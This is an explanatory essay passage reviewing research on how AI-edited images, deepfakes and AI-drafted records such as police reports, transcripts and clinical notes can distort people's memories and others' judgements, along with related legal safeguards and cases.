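The psychologists who pasted children into pictures of a balloon, or added a red cross to a quiz screen, edited their images by hand. Generative AI can now make such changes from a typed request, and phone apps offer this for family photographs. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first experiments on how these edits affect memory. The team, which included Elizabeth Loftus and worked mostly at the MIT Media Lab, published the study in April 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

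The researchers recruited 200 American adults online and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 50. Everyone spent two minutes looking through 24 pictures, including a wedding, politicians shaking hands and a portrait of an astronaut, and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. One group then saw the same pictures again. Another saw the set after the researchers had altered 12 of the pictures with Photoshop's AI tools, for example by changing a woman's expression, adding a military vehicle or removing signs of melting ice. The other two groups watched five-second videos that an AI tool called Dream Machine had generated, from the unedited pictures for one group and from the edited pictures for the other.

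The researchers had told participants they would be giving feedback on a filter. Instead, they asked 24 questions about the original pictures, such as whether the participant remembered seeing the bride smile. Each question came with a copy of the picture with the relevant detail hidden. Participants could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory.

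The table gives the average results for the 12 pictures that the researchers altered for some of the groups.

| What the group saw second | False memories (of 12) | Correct answers (of 12) | Confidence in false memories (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited images | 2.27 | 7.94 | 4.54 |
| Videos of unedited images | 2.84 | 6.98 | 4.38 |
| Edited images | 3.77 | 6.47 | 5.03 |
| Videos of edited images | 4.64 | 5.26 | 5.41 |

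People who saw edited images made, on average, about one and a half more errors than people who saw the originals twice. People who saw videos made from the edited images made almost two and a half more than that same group. On the other 12 pictures, which the researchers never edited, the four groups did about equally well, so the extra errors came from the edits and not from one group having worse memories.

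Turning an edited picture into a video may make it more misleading, but this is less certain. People who watched such videos gave fewer correct answers than those who saw the edited stills (p = .008) and were more confident in their errors (p = .02). But Pataranutaporn and colleagues do not report a statistically significant difference in the number of false memories. Videos made from unedited pictures didn't clearly increase errors either.

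The control group probably makes the edits look more harmful than they were. People in that group saw each original twice, so they had a second chance to notice whether the bride was smiling. Those who saw an edited version saw the true detail only once, for about five seconds. A fairer comparison would include people who saw no second set, or one with the relevant details hidden.

These false memories were also much more minor than a false memory of a balloon ride. People misremembered details in strangers' photographs, which is closer to misremembering broken glass in Loftus and Palmer's experiment. Someone who never noticed the bride's expression could take it from the second picture without losing any memory of the first. The bride herself would have more information to draw on. Because the test came within minutes, the experiment can't show whether the errors would last or whether people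 would correct them given time to think.

### What a label can do

The edited pictures misled people even though participants had some warning. The instructions described the second set as "filtered" versions of the first, and the pictures carried the label "AI-enhanced image". Pataranutaporn and colleagues take the result as support for earlier evidence that passive labels may not be enough.

However, every group saw the label, including the people whose pictures had not been edited. Without an unlabelled group, the experiment can't measure how many errors, if any, the label prevented. The wording was also mild. "Enhanced" suggests brighter colours or a sharper image, so a participant could believe the label without suspecting that someone had added a military vehicle. A label such as "objects in this picture have been added or removed" might work better, but the experiment didn't test one.

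General scepticism doesn't seem to be a good substitute for a specific warning. Participants who distrusted official information and the media were not significantly less likely to form false memories, and neither were those who knew more about AI filters. Younger people were slightly more susceptible than older ones.

A label also has to be remembered if it is to help when the person later recalls the picture without it. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, studied a related problem with text. They showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements on simplified screenshots of six websites, three with content written by AI and three with content written by people. In a surprise test, participants were good at recognising the statements but almost never remembered the site. Using a statistical model to separate memory from guessing, the researchers estimated that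 participants who had forgotten the specific site had a 12% chance of remembering that its content was written by people, and no chance of remembering that it was written by AI.

Participants may have ignored where the statements came from, since nobody had told them it mattered. Metzger and colleagues did not test prominent labels, and they plan to make the sources more noticeable in their next study. Still, their result suggests that a labelled fake could mislead people if they remember its content but forget the warning.

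Asking people to check the material may protect them better. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* that errors in an AI-written police report distorted readers' memory of an incident. Looking for errors or watching body-camera footage largely prevented this.

### Deepfaked films and plain text

Nobody in the MIT experiment read a description of the changes, so the experiment can't show whether an AI-edited picture misleads people more than a false sentence would. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) made that comparison using films in *Face/Off*. They told 436 people that the study was about opinions of recent remakes. Each participant read short descriptions of six remakes, two of which did not exist, and also watched clips for three of the six. The clips of the fake remakes were deepfakes made by YouTube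 and Reddit users, such as one with Will Smith in the lead role of *The Matrix*.

Participants later rated how convincing each deepfake was, from 0 to 100. The table compares these ratings with the share of people who reported remembering the fake film.

| Fake remake | How convincing | Remembered after text and clip | Remembered after text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Matrix* | 50 | 39% | 45% |
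| *The Shining* | 62 | 40% | 39% |
| *Captain Marvel* | 70 | 75% | 70% |
| *Indiana Jones* | 72 | 42% | 44% |

None of the differences between the two formats was statistically significant. The choice of film mattered much more. Participants found the *Indiana Jones* and *Captain Marvel* clips about equally convincing, yet far more of them remembered the fake *Captain Marvel*, whether or not they had seen the clip.

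The average false memory rate of 49% needs some caution because Murphy and colleagues counted people as remembering a film if they said they had seen it, had seen clips or trailers, or had only heard of it. Thinking you have heard of a remake is much weaker than remembering watching it. This broad definition applied to both formats, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them, but it could hide a difference because the rates would not have changed if the clips had led people to say they had seen a film instead of only having heard of it.

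The researchers then told participants that some of the remakes might be fake, and asked how likely each was to be real. Clips raised the average rating of the genuine remakes from 62 to 71 out of 100. Deepfake clips did not raise the ratings of the fake remakes, which averaged 29 with a clip and 30 with only a sentence.

Experiments on news and politics have had similar results. In *Deepfake false memories*, Murphy and Flynn (2021) gave 682 people invented news stories as text alone, with a photograph or with a deepfake. Some people who saw the deepfakes reported false memories, but the deepfakes did not consistently produce more of them than the other formats. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) reports an experiment with 443 people on homemade deepfakes of fabricated political scandals. The deepfakes planted false memories and in some cases reduced people's stated intention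 to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than text.

These results are good evidence that a false claim doesn't need a realistic video to distort memory. They fit the balloon experiment, in which a short written description worked at least as well as a doctored photograph. Murphy and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that a video leaves people less to imagine.

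But the participants had little reason to doubt a claim about a film or a politician. A person can easily have missed a remake, and a sentence is enough to suggest that it exists. By contrast, people can check an accusation about their own behaviour against their memory, and in the gambling quiz, showing students the footage persuaded more of them than only telling them about it. Realism may therefore matter most when a recording is used as proof against what a person remembers.

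The clips in the film experiment were also only moderately convincing, and the technology has improved since. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that pictures made with ChatGPT can now pass for real photographs of people the viewer recognizes. More convincing deepfakes might perform better against text than the 2023 ones did, although the *Indiana Jones* clip had no advantage from being the most convincing of the four.

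### Videos of oneself

Users of OpenAI's Sora app recorded their face, spoke a few numbers and turned their head, and could then ask for an AI-generated video of themselves doing almost anything. They could also let friends use their likeness. According to the neuroscientist and writer Tim Requarth (2026), the app reached a million downloads in five days, and OpenAI shut it down six months later.

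Requarth interviewed two heavy users. Andrew Deutsch, who has worked in animation and augmented reality for 20 years, made a video of himself climbing Mount Rushmore and watched it several times. A few weeks later, while getting his dog ready for a walk, he briefly seemed to remember the climb. "It felt like a memory, very faintly," he said.

Elena Piech, who produces virtual-reality experiences, said she could picture the layout of a futuristic city she had only seen her double visit. The videos set in her own apartment unsettled her most. Sora had apparently reconstructed the room from the background of her first recording and got it, in her words, "65 percent there". After watching a video Deutsch had made of the two of them jet-skiing in New York, she felt to some extent as though they had really spent time together. After watching her double dance fluently a few times, she began to feel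 that perhaps she could dance that way too.

Neither of them believed that the events had happened. At most, they had faint non-believed memories, and briefly picturing a video you have watched repeatedly may not count even as that. The two knew each other, one was a friend of Requarth's, and both described their experiences to someone who was writing about the subject. Requarth explains their reports through brain systems for memory and familiarity, but nobody measured their brain activity. The reports suggest what researchers could test, but they can't show how often such experiences occur or whether they develop into false memories.

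Loftus told Requarth that plausibility would make a difference. A person who sees a picture of themselves in a Siberian prison may have a strange feeling, but will know they have never been there, and the same should apply to Mount Rushmore. A video of an ordinary evening in their living room is harder to rule out, because they have had many such evenings and forgotten most of them. If Loftus is right, a forger would gain more by faking ordinary scenes than unusual ones.

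People who make a video of themselves also have a strong defence at first, because they remember making it. Requarth suggests that this memory may fade while the scene remains. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect support. In the study, 184 people thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and wrote a sentence about each solution, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from.

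People were worst at remembering the source of their work when they had shared it with the chatbot. If AI had helped with the idea and they had written the sentence alone, their odds of correctly naming the source of the idea were 95% lower than if they had done both unaided. They also overestimated their accuracy. People can therefore forget within a week that AI helped them make something. But forgetting who thought of an idea is a much smaller mistake than believing you climbed a mountain when you didn't, and the experiment involved no images.

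In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people in Australia to edit their own photographs with generative AI. Each person brought three meaningful pictures, taken about one, five and ten years earlier. The researchers asked whether they wanted to change anything, for instance to reflect how they had felt at the time or to match what they remembered. Participants generally cared more about whether a picture felt right than whether it was accurate. They readily changed the surroundings but considered edits unacceptable if they affected a person's identity, particularly the face.

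That restraint may protect people less than it seems to. In the MIT experiment, people who saw the original pictures twice gave wrong answers to 9.5% of the questions about surroundings, such as the time of day or the background, while those who saw edited stills gave wrong answers to 24.8%. The experiment used only a few pictures, and they didn't come from the participants' lives, but the results suggest that a change people regard as harmless can still affect what they remember.

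Wu and colleagues interviewed participants about their experience of editing, in a single session of about 90 minutes, but did not measure whether anyone's memory had become less accurate. In another experiment, *Generative AI-assisted self-visualization and self-concept clarity*, people looked at an AI-generated image based on their own description of themselves. The experiment measured how clear their idea of themselves was, not what they remembered.

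### The missing experiment on confessions

*AI-generated media and the erosion of trust in legal settings*, a review published in November 2025, states that no research had directly examined the potential of generative AI to distort memory and elicit false confessions. The claim about memory is too broad, because the MIT experiment had appeared at CHI that April. The claim about false confessions still seems true, as there appears to be no published experiment in which researchers accused people of something they had not done and showed them an AI-generated video of it. No one seems to have tested whether showing people AI images of themselves in events that never happened gives them false memories of those events.

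Researchers could run such an experiment by adapting the gambling quiz. They could show some students an AI-generated clip of themselves taking money, show others a clip edited by hand, and tell a third group only that a video existed. They would also need to accuse a fourth group without mentioning any evidence. They could then measure belief and memory separately, on the same day and again some weeks later.

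For now, the hand-edited videos are the best available guide. The software used to make a video shouldn't matter to someone who believes the video is real, so a convincing AI-generated clip should have much the same effect as the older forgeries. It is unclear whether people would still believe such a clip. Even the suspicious students in the 2008 quiz did not question the footage, but an innocent person shown a fabricated video today has probably heard of deepfakes and may find it easier to conclude that the video is wrong.

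## Altered records of what a person said or did

People who see a fabricated video of themselves cheating know that someone is accusing them, which gives them a reason to question the video. They have less reason to question a record of their own statement, so if someone changes an answer in it, they may mistake the altered answer for their own.

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed at once only 13% of the time, or about a quarter of the time if people who said afterwards that they had suspected something are included. The others defended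 a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected woman had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

A preference between two strangers' faces may be weak. People are somewhat better at noticing a switch when they have to recognise someone they have met. In 2013 Anna Sagana and colleagues sent two experimenters, posing as tourists, to talk to 71 pedestrians in a European city. The pedestrians then tried to pick each experimenter out of six photographs. When the researchers switched one of the chosen photographs, about 41% of the pedestrians didn't notice.

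Poor memory only partly explains why people miss such changes. According to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, pedestrians who had picked the right person were more likely to say at the end of the study that they had noticed a switch. But those who noticed it immediately had been no more accurate than those who missed it. In other experiments, people have missed switches made only minutes after they chose. A witness who remembers an event well may therefore still overlook a change in their statement about it.

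### Witnesses who read altered versions of their own answers

Accepting a switched answer doesn't necessarily change what a person remembers. In two experiments published in 2016, Kevin Cochran, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues tested whether it can. In the first, described in Scientific American's *Picture this*, they showed 186 participants a slideshow of a woman interacting with three other people and asked questions about what they had seen. The researchers later showed participants their answers, after secretly changing some, and then tested their memory again. In the second, participants picked a suspect from a line-up, and the researchers altered the record of their choice.

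In both experiments, most participants did not notice the changes, and their later answers moved towards the altered versions. The researchers called the failure to recognise one's own memory reports "memory blindness".

A Swedish experiment, *Self-delivered misinformation*, found a similar effect with different materials. Participants watched a short film and filled in a questionnaire about it. The researchers used removable stickers to change some of the answers, then asked participants to explain them. Most participants accepted at least some of the changed answers as their own. On a second questionnaire, most of those who had accepted a changed answer altered their account of the film to match, while only a small minority of a control group, whose answers had been left alone, changed theirs.

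That comparison probably overstates the effect. People who missed the changes may have been guessing when they first answered, whereas the control group also included people with firm memories. Participants also had to justify the altered answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading a false record from that of explaining it. The researchers thought that explaining it mattered. People are more easily misled by a source they trust, and here participants were in effect their own source. They also had to supply any images of the false detail themselves, which may have strengthened the effect.

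Neither team's results show clearly that participants came to remember the false details. A person who gives the altered answer on a second test may remember the event differently, or may just be repeating a record they trust. A court would hear the same false testimony in either case.

Altered records can also affect how people remember a feeling. In 2019 Urban, Loftus and colleagues had people put a hand in painfully cold water and rate the pain. The researchers later showed participants their ratings, after secretly lowering some of them, and asked for explanations. In a later session, people who had seen lowered ratings remembered the task as less painful than the others did.

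An altered record can change someone's account of a single detail more easily than their account of a whole event, because people remember details less well and the rest of the record is accurate. In the Belgian study described earlier, fewer than one in five people accepted the childhood event they had supposedly confirmed. Most errors in AI-written records involve single details.

### Police reports drafted by AI

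In the United States, some police officers use Axon's Draft One, a program that writes reports from body-camera audio. Resch describes the process in *Generative Suspicion*, drawing on work by the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson. Software converts the audio to text, and the officer selects the type of crime from 12 categories and indicates its severity and whether there was an arrest. Draft One then writes a narrative, leaving bracketed gaps for details such as names and legal justifications. The officer must fill the gaps, edit the draft and sign off on it.

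Axon's guide tells officers to narrate events aloud and to "echo back" what suspects say so that the microphone picks it up. The program also replaces some words with supposedly more objective ones. The final report may therefore contain the officer's paraphrase of a suspect, reworded by software, instead of the suspect's own words.

Unlike Cochran's witnesses, who had already given their own answers, an officer who reads the draft may not have written anything yet, so the draft can shape their first account. If the draft contains an error, the officer may later testify to it in good faith.

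In 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, found a plausible error of this sort in a Draft One report, which placed an officer at a scene where the officer had not been. They stopped accepting police narratives written with AI. Other errors are easier to catch. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) describes a Utah case in which someone noticed, before a report was submitted, that the draft said an officer had turned into a frog. The software had picked up a Disney film playing in the background.

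These cases show that such errors happen, but not how often. Resch argues that Axon has recognised the problem, since it asks officers, in its quality survey, to flag "False Statements" and "Incorrect Timelines". But asking about such errors would be sensible even if they were rare.

The body-camera recording normally survives, at least for a time, so an investigator can check what people said, but the draft of the report is often lost. Resch cites research by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, which found that Draft One does not keep original drafts or full prompt histories. Without them, nobody can tell which sentences the officer wrote and which they only approved. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they had no way to find out which of their reports AI had helped to write.

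### Transcripts and clinical notes

Automatic transcripts are closer to the memory-blindness experiments, because witnesses or suspects may have to check a transcript of their own interview. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial speech-recognition systems got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Resch reports that the US Department of Justice has warned of similar problems with Mexican Spanish and Haitian Creole. When software also translates the interview, the speaker may not be able to read the record they are supposed to confirm.

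Speech recognition has improved since 2020, but later systems can invent sentences, which are more misleading than garbled words because they may read perfectly well. Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that about 1% of transcripts by OpenAI's Whisper contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were potentially harmful, for instance because they added violence. The rate doesn't transfer directly to interviews, because the recordings dated from before such systems were common in police work and included many people with a language disorder.

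Doctors also use AI to turn consultations into clinical notes. In a 2025 study by Elham Asgari and colleagues, clinicians checked nearly 13,000 sentences in AI-written notes. They found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences and an omission rate of 3.45%. At 1.47%, a little over a third of 30-sentence notes would contain invented content, if the errors were scattered at random.

Patients increasingly read their medical notes online. If a note understates the pain a patient reported, reading it could change what the patient later says about that pain. The cold-water experiment gives some reason to think so, but its participants were not ill, and they also had to explain their altered ratings, which patients rarely have to do.

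Correcting a transcript or note depends on having the audio. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that Nabla, a company whose medical transcription tool was based on Whisper, erased the recordings for what it called data safety reasons. This protects patients' privacy, but it leaves doctors and patients with only their memories to check the note against.

### Phone photographs and the memory of chat assistants

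Phones alter photographs automatically. In 2023 a Reddit user displayed a deliberately blurred picture of the moon on a screen and photographed it with a Samsung phone. The phone's software added sharp craters that weren't in the picture. This demonstration involved only the moon and did not measure how often phones add false detail. The edits that misled people in the MIT experiment went well beyond a phone's usual default edits.

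Photo apps often keep the original when someone edits a picture. Default processing is harder to reverse because it happens as the phone takes the picture. There may be no unprocessed version unless the owner has set the phone to save a raw file as well.

Chat assistants store short facts about their users, such as a job, an illness or a preference. Researchers have mainly measured how well assistants retrieve these facts. On the 2024 benchmark *LongMemEval*, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, commercial assistants and other language models were about 30% less accurate when they had to remember information across many conversations. Their errors included failing to update a fact after the user had corrected it. Assistants have changed much since then, and the benchmark did not test whether users accept a false fact about themselves.

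Choice blindness suggests that some people might accept an altered record of what they said, especially about their preferences, which people often can't check against any particular memory. The original conversation would show what they said, but it may no longer exist. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in 2024, it stored remembered facts separately from the chats, so a fact could remain after the user deleted the conversation it came from.

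### Disclosure and retention rules in Utah and California

Axon requires officers to acknowledge that AI wrote a draft, but Resch notes that the company does not require the final report to include that disclosure. Two states have since required disclosure by law. A Utah law passed in 2025 requires police reports written wholly or partly with generative AI to include a disclosure, and requires their authors to certify that they have checked them for accuracy.

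California's rules, in force since January 2026, go further. The report must name the AI program, and the officer must sign a statement that they have reviewed it and that the facts are true. The police must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which audio or video was used to produce the draft.

A defence lawyer in California can therefore compare the draft with the final report and the recording, which helps to establish what the software wrote and what the officer changed. The comparison doesn't show what the officer remembered before reading the draft, because neither state requires officers to write their own account first.

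Both laws cover only police reports, so they don't help a patient whose medical note is wrong or a user whose AI assistant has stored something false about them. A model law by the Policing Project at New York University would also require that the person under investigation be told that police had used AI in the case.

### The Derbyshire investigation

Disclosure rules assume that an officer wants the report to be accurate, but that may not always be true. Detectives in England are investigating a Derbyshire colleague accused of creating evidence with AI. According to Irish Legal News' *England*, sources allege that he used a chatbot to prepare victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors. He allegedly told it to make the statements as powerful as possible and to produce material likely to support a charge. One source said he had used "good-sounding words" to get outcomes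 he believed were justified.

A victim impact statement should describe, in the victim's own words, what the crime did to them. If a victim reads an exaggerated version and accepts it, they may later testify to feelings they did not originally report, and a defence lawyer could use the difference to attack an honest witness's credibility. The press reports do not say that this happened to anyone in the Derbyshire cases.

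The force is investigating the detective on suspicion of perverting the course of justice. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 the force had suspended him, several rape convictions were under review, and no one had been charged. Cedar News' *Derbyshire Police Officer Investigated Over Alleged AI-Generated Evidence in England* (2026) reported on 22 October that the allegations were still under investigation.

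A second inquiry in the same force concerns a different officer, according to Daily News' *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates serious complaints against police, is examining a senior detective's use of Microsoft Copilot between May 2025 and June 2026. TechSpot reports that the detective allegedly used it to assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations. The force had approved Copilot for drafting and summarising, but had barred officers from entering sensitive case information. The detective has received a notice of alleged gross misconduct, and the watchdog has made no finding.

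Alex Murray, who heads the national centre for AI in policing, has told several forces to stop using AI to draft court statements for now. In June he said he knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence*.

### Safeguards with evidence and safeguards without

Checking a draft against its source has the most direct experimental support, from Spearing and colleagues' experiment on AI-written police reports. But their readers knew they had a task to do, and a busy officer may only skim. Axon can insert absurd sentences that officers must remove, such as one about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels". This tests whether officers have read the draft, but not whether they would catch a plausible error, such as the officer wrongly placed at a scene in King County.

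Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer writing in Police Professional, accepts that thorough checking would also use up some of the time saved by using AI, but thinks this may be necessary in criminal cases.

The evidence for having people record their own account before they see a draft is mixed. In 2012, Fiona Gabbert and colleagues found that witnesses who filled in a detailed, structured questionnaire soon after an event were less affected by misinformation a week later. But in 2009, Jason Chan and colleagues found that people who took a simpler memory test before hearing misinformation were more likely to repeat the false details. The form of the first account may matter, since Gabbert's questionnaire encouraged much fuller recall.

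An early account also gives no protection if somebody can alter it. Every participant in the memory-blindness experiments had first recorded their own answers, and the researchers misled them by changing those answers. An early account is therefore more reliable for checking later versions than for strengthening memory. To make that check possible, the witness or an independent body should hold a copy that the police can't edit.

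Proposals to keep the original and log every edit are so far supported more by legal argument than by experiments on memory. Resch compares drafts, prompts and edit histories to a laboratory's bench notes, which let an outsider check how it reached a result. He argues that courts should presume a report unreliable if police have not kept these records. The records would probably help a court find an alteration once someone suspected it. They would help the witness less, because a person who accepts a changed answer as their own has no reason to ask for the log.

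Showing people the changes could solve that problem. Resch describes a proposal to preserve "redline" versions of AI-assisted reports, which mark every human edit. When police ask a witness to sign a revised statement, they could likewise mark each difference from the first account. Researchers could test this by repeating Cochran's experiment and marking the altered answers for half of the participants.

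## Why other people believe the fabrication over the person

An employer, police officer or juror who watches a recording of someone else has no memory of the event to check it against. If the person in the recording says it is false, the viewer has to decide whether the recording looks or sounds fake and how much to trust the denial.

### How well people spot synthetic media

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers. According to its preprint, *As good as chance*, people told real from fake correctly 55.5% of the time on average, when guessing would usually give 50%. The confidence interval was 48.9% to 62.1%, so people may have done no better than guessing. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same average, 56.1%, for still pictures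 of faces. The researchers concluded that people do beat chance. However, an advantage of six percentage points is little help to someone whose job depends on the answer.

Tests with newer video generators have had slightly better results. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% correctly. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) tested 87 people and found an accuracy of 60%. Participants recognised 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it had generated from a text description.

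People also mistake genuine footage for fake. Participants in the smaller test called about half of the real nature clips AI-generated. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 reviewers correctly identified generated crisis videos 60.3% of the time, but also labelled real ones as generated 22.8% of the time.

Voices may be harder to judge than faces. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) asked 172 young adults to tell real faces and voices from AI-generated ones. Participants classified 65.5% of faces and 54.0% of voices correctly, and leaned towards answering "real" for both. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) asked listeners whether two clips came from the same speaker, without mentioning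 AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker's voice, listeners said they were the same person about 80% of the time.

Those listeners did not know the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone might be less convincing to a partner or close friend, though it tested only unfamiliar voices. If so, a clone of an accused person's voice would be less likely to fool their family than a jury.

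People's confidence in their judgements does not reliably show whether they are right. Participants in Xue and colleagues' study predicted their own scores well on average but overrated themselves relative to other people. Those who used AI tools more, or thought they knew more about AI, were more overconfident. In Ivory and colleagues' experiment, people were no better than chance at telling which of their judgements about voices were correct.

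Detection software is not a dependable substitute for human judgment. University of Florida (2026) reports that programs identified deepfake faces in photographs with up to 97% accuracy but performed at chance on videos, which people judged more accurately.

Most participants in these experiments knew they were looking for fakes. Ivory and colleagues point out that people with no reason to be suspicious may do considerably worse.

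### Belief after a warning

A viewer who can't spot a fake might still disregard it after a warning. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this with fake confessions in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In their first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video of John Carter, an invented local official, admitting he took a bribe, seemingly filmed in secret in a bar. The researchers made the fake version by replacing one actor's face with another's.

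Before watching, some participants read a warning that the video was a deepfake. Others read a general warning that deepfakes exist, or no warning. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. Participants then rated Carter's guilt on a seven-point scale, with "impossible to say" in the middle, and explained their answers. The third experiment, in Britain, used an AI-generated video of an invented vegan influencer confessing that someone had seen her eating meat.

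The table gives the share of participants who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe | Fake | not tested | not tested | 53.3% |
| 2: bribe | Fake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| | Genuine | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| 3: eating meat | Fake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| | Genuine | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

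In the control groups, 12.0% of participants in the first experiment and 10.4% in the second gave such answers. The specific warning in the second experiment therefore removed about half of the fake video's effect.

Some participants may have relied on the fake because they doubted the warning. But in each experiment, about half of those who said they thought the video was a deepfake still used it to conclude that the person was guilty. These groups contained only 30 to 52 people, and they probably included some who had answered "maybe yes" when asked if the video was fake and so could reasonably have given it some weight.

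A bigger difficulty is that John Carter is fictional. The video of him was fake even within the fiction, but some participants may have treated his confession as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested it. Carter also never denied the charge, so the experiments don't show how people weigh a fake against a denial.

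Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found a similar pattern with a fake accuser. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in Britain read about an invented hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman who said she had recognised a local politician at the wheel. Warning viewers that the video was probably false reduced their belief in his guilt, but they still thought him guiltier than people who had not seen the video. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman as either a respected doctor or a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the convictions together removed only about half of the video's effect.

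Spearing and colleagues suggest that rejecting the accusation left participants with a crime and no culprit, so they blamed the only person who had been named. If that is right, people may find a denial more convincing when the accused can also explain what happened. The researchers did not test this, because they never offered participants another suspect. They also didn't compare the video with a written accusation, so their results can't show whether the video had more influence.

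A fuller correction may work better than a label. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* reports that in a follow-up to the experiment on homemade political deepfakes, 300 people showed no lasting measurable change in their beliefs or memories after a debriefing. But those researchers could say that they had made the videos, whereas the target of a forgery often can't prove where it came from. Journalists' corrections may also fall short. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) describes a study in which standard fact-checks did not fully repair the damage to politicians' reputations.

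### Confessions that survive their withdrawal

Suspects who confess falsely under pressure and later withdraw the confession face a similar problem, since they have to persuade others to disregard what they said. Ewanation and Maeder (2021), in *The Interactive Effects of Race and Expert Testimony on Jurors' Perceptions*, gave 591 Americans eligible for jury service the transcript of a fictional double-murder trial. The defendant had confessed and then retracted it. He testified that he had spent more than five hours handcuffed to a desk and that an officer had threatened him with a gun. The other evidence was circumstantial, such as a witness who had seen someone fitting his general description running away.

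About 27% of these mock jurors convicted him of first-degree murder, and 61% convicted him of either that or a lesser charge. The researchers did not show anyone the same case without the confession, so they could not determine how many convictions the confession caused.

Half of the jurors also read expert testimony that long interrogations and remarks excusing the crime can lead innocent people to confess. The testimony had no significant effect overall. Among White jurors, it roughly doubled the odds of acquittal when the defendant was Black, but made no clear difference when he was White.

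Jurors do sometimes take police pressure into account. In an earlier experiment that Ewanation and Maeder describe, jurors convicted less often when police had put medium or high pressure on the suspect than when the pressure was low. Expert testimony also reduced convictions, but at every level of pressure, so it may have made jurors warier of confessions in general without helping them recognise the unreliable ones.

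A confession can also change how people interpret other evidence. Ewanation and Maeder cite experiments in which mock jurors usually sided with DNA evidence that contradicted a confession, but guilty verdicts became significantly more common when the prosecution offered a theory to explain the conflict, such as that the DNA showed only that the defendant had not ejaculated. A confession can also sway witnesses, as in Kassin and Hasel's line-up experiment, and withdrawing the confession doesn't undo that influence.

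### The cost of a denial

Being forced to deny something can harm a person even if everyone believes the denial. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) call this illocutionary harm. Illocutionary acts are things people do by speaking, such as promising, confessing or denying, and someone suffers illocutionary harm when they are wrongly compelled to perform one. They retell a legend, almost certainly untrue, that Lyndon Johnson told an aide to spread a rumour that his opponent had sex with pigs. In the story, Johnson knew nobody would believe the rumour, but he wanted to make the man deny it.

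Rini and Cohen argue that compelled speech, besides causing distress and damaging reputations, wrongs people as speakers because it takes away their control over what they say and when. They draw on the philosopher Rachel McKinney's work on coerced confessions.

Their best example is a hypothetical fake video in which an actress announces that she is a lesbian, which is true but which she has chosen not to discuss in public. She must now confirm it or lie. The video has wronged her even if nobody thinks less of her, so damage to her reputation can't fully explain the wrong. A defender of the simpler view could still call this a violation of privacy.

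*Defamation in the time of Deepfakes* (George, 2024) recounts an attack on the Indian investigative journalist Rana Ayyub. In April 2018, Ayyub had been campaigning for justice after the rape and murder of an eight-year-old girl when she learned that a pornographic deepfake of her was circulating online. People shared it tens of thousands of times. Strangers asked what she charged for sex, and she went to hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations.

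Ayyub had to draw attention to the video to deny that she was the woman in it. George notes that many women in this position stay silent because speaking out may provoke retaliation and bring the video more viewers. Ayyub published her own account that November, but wrote that she had "self-censored quite a bit out of necessity" since the video appeared. Her case therefore fits Rini and Cohen's idea only in part, because the video pressured her to speak about something she had never done but also made her say less about other subjects.

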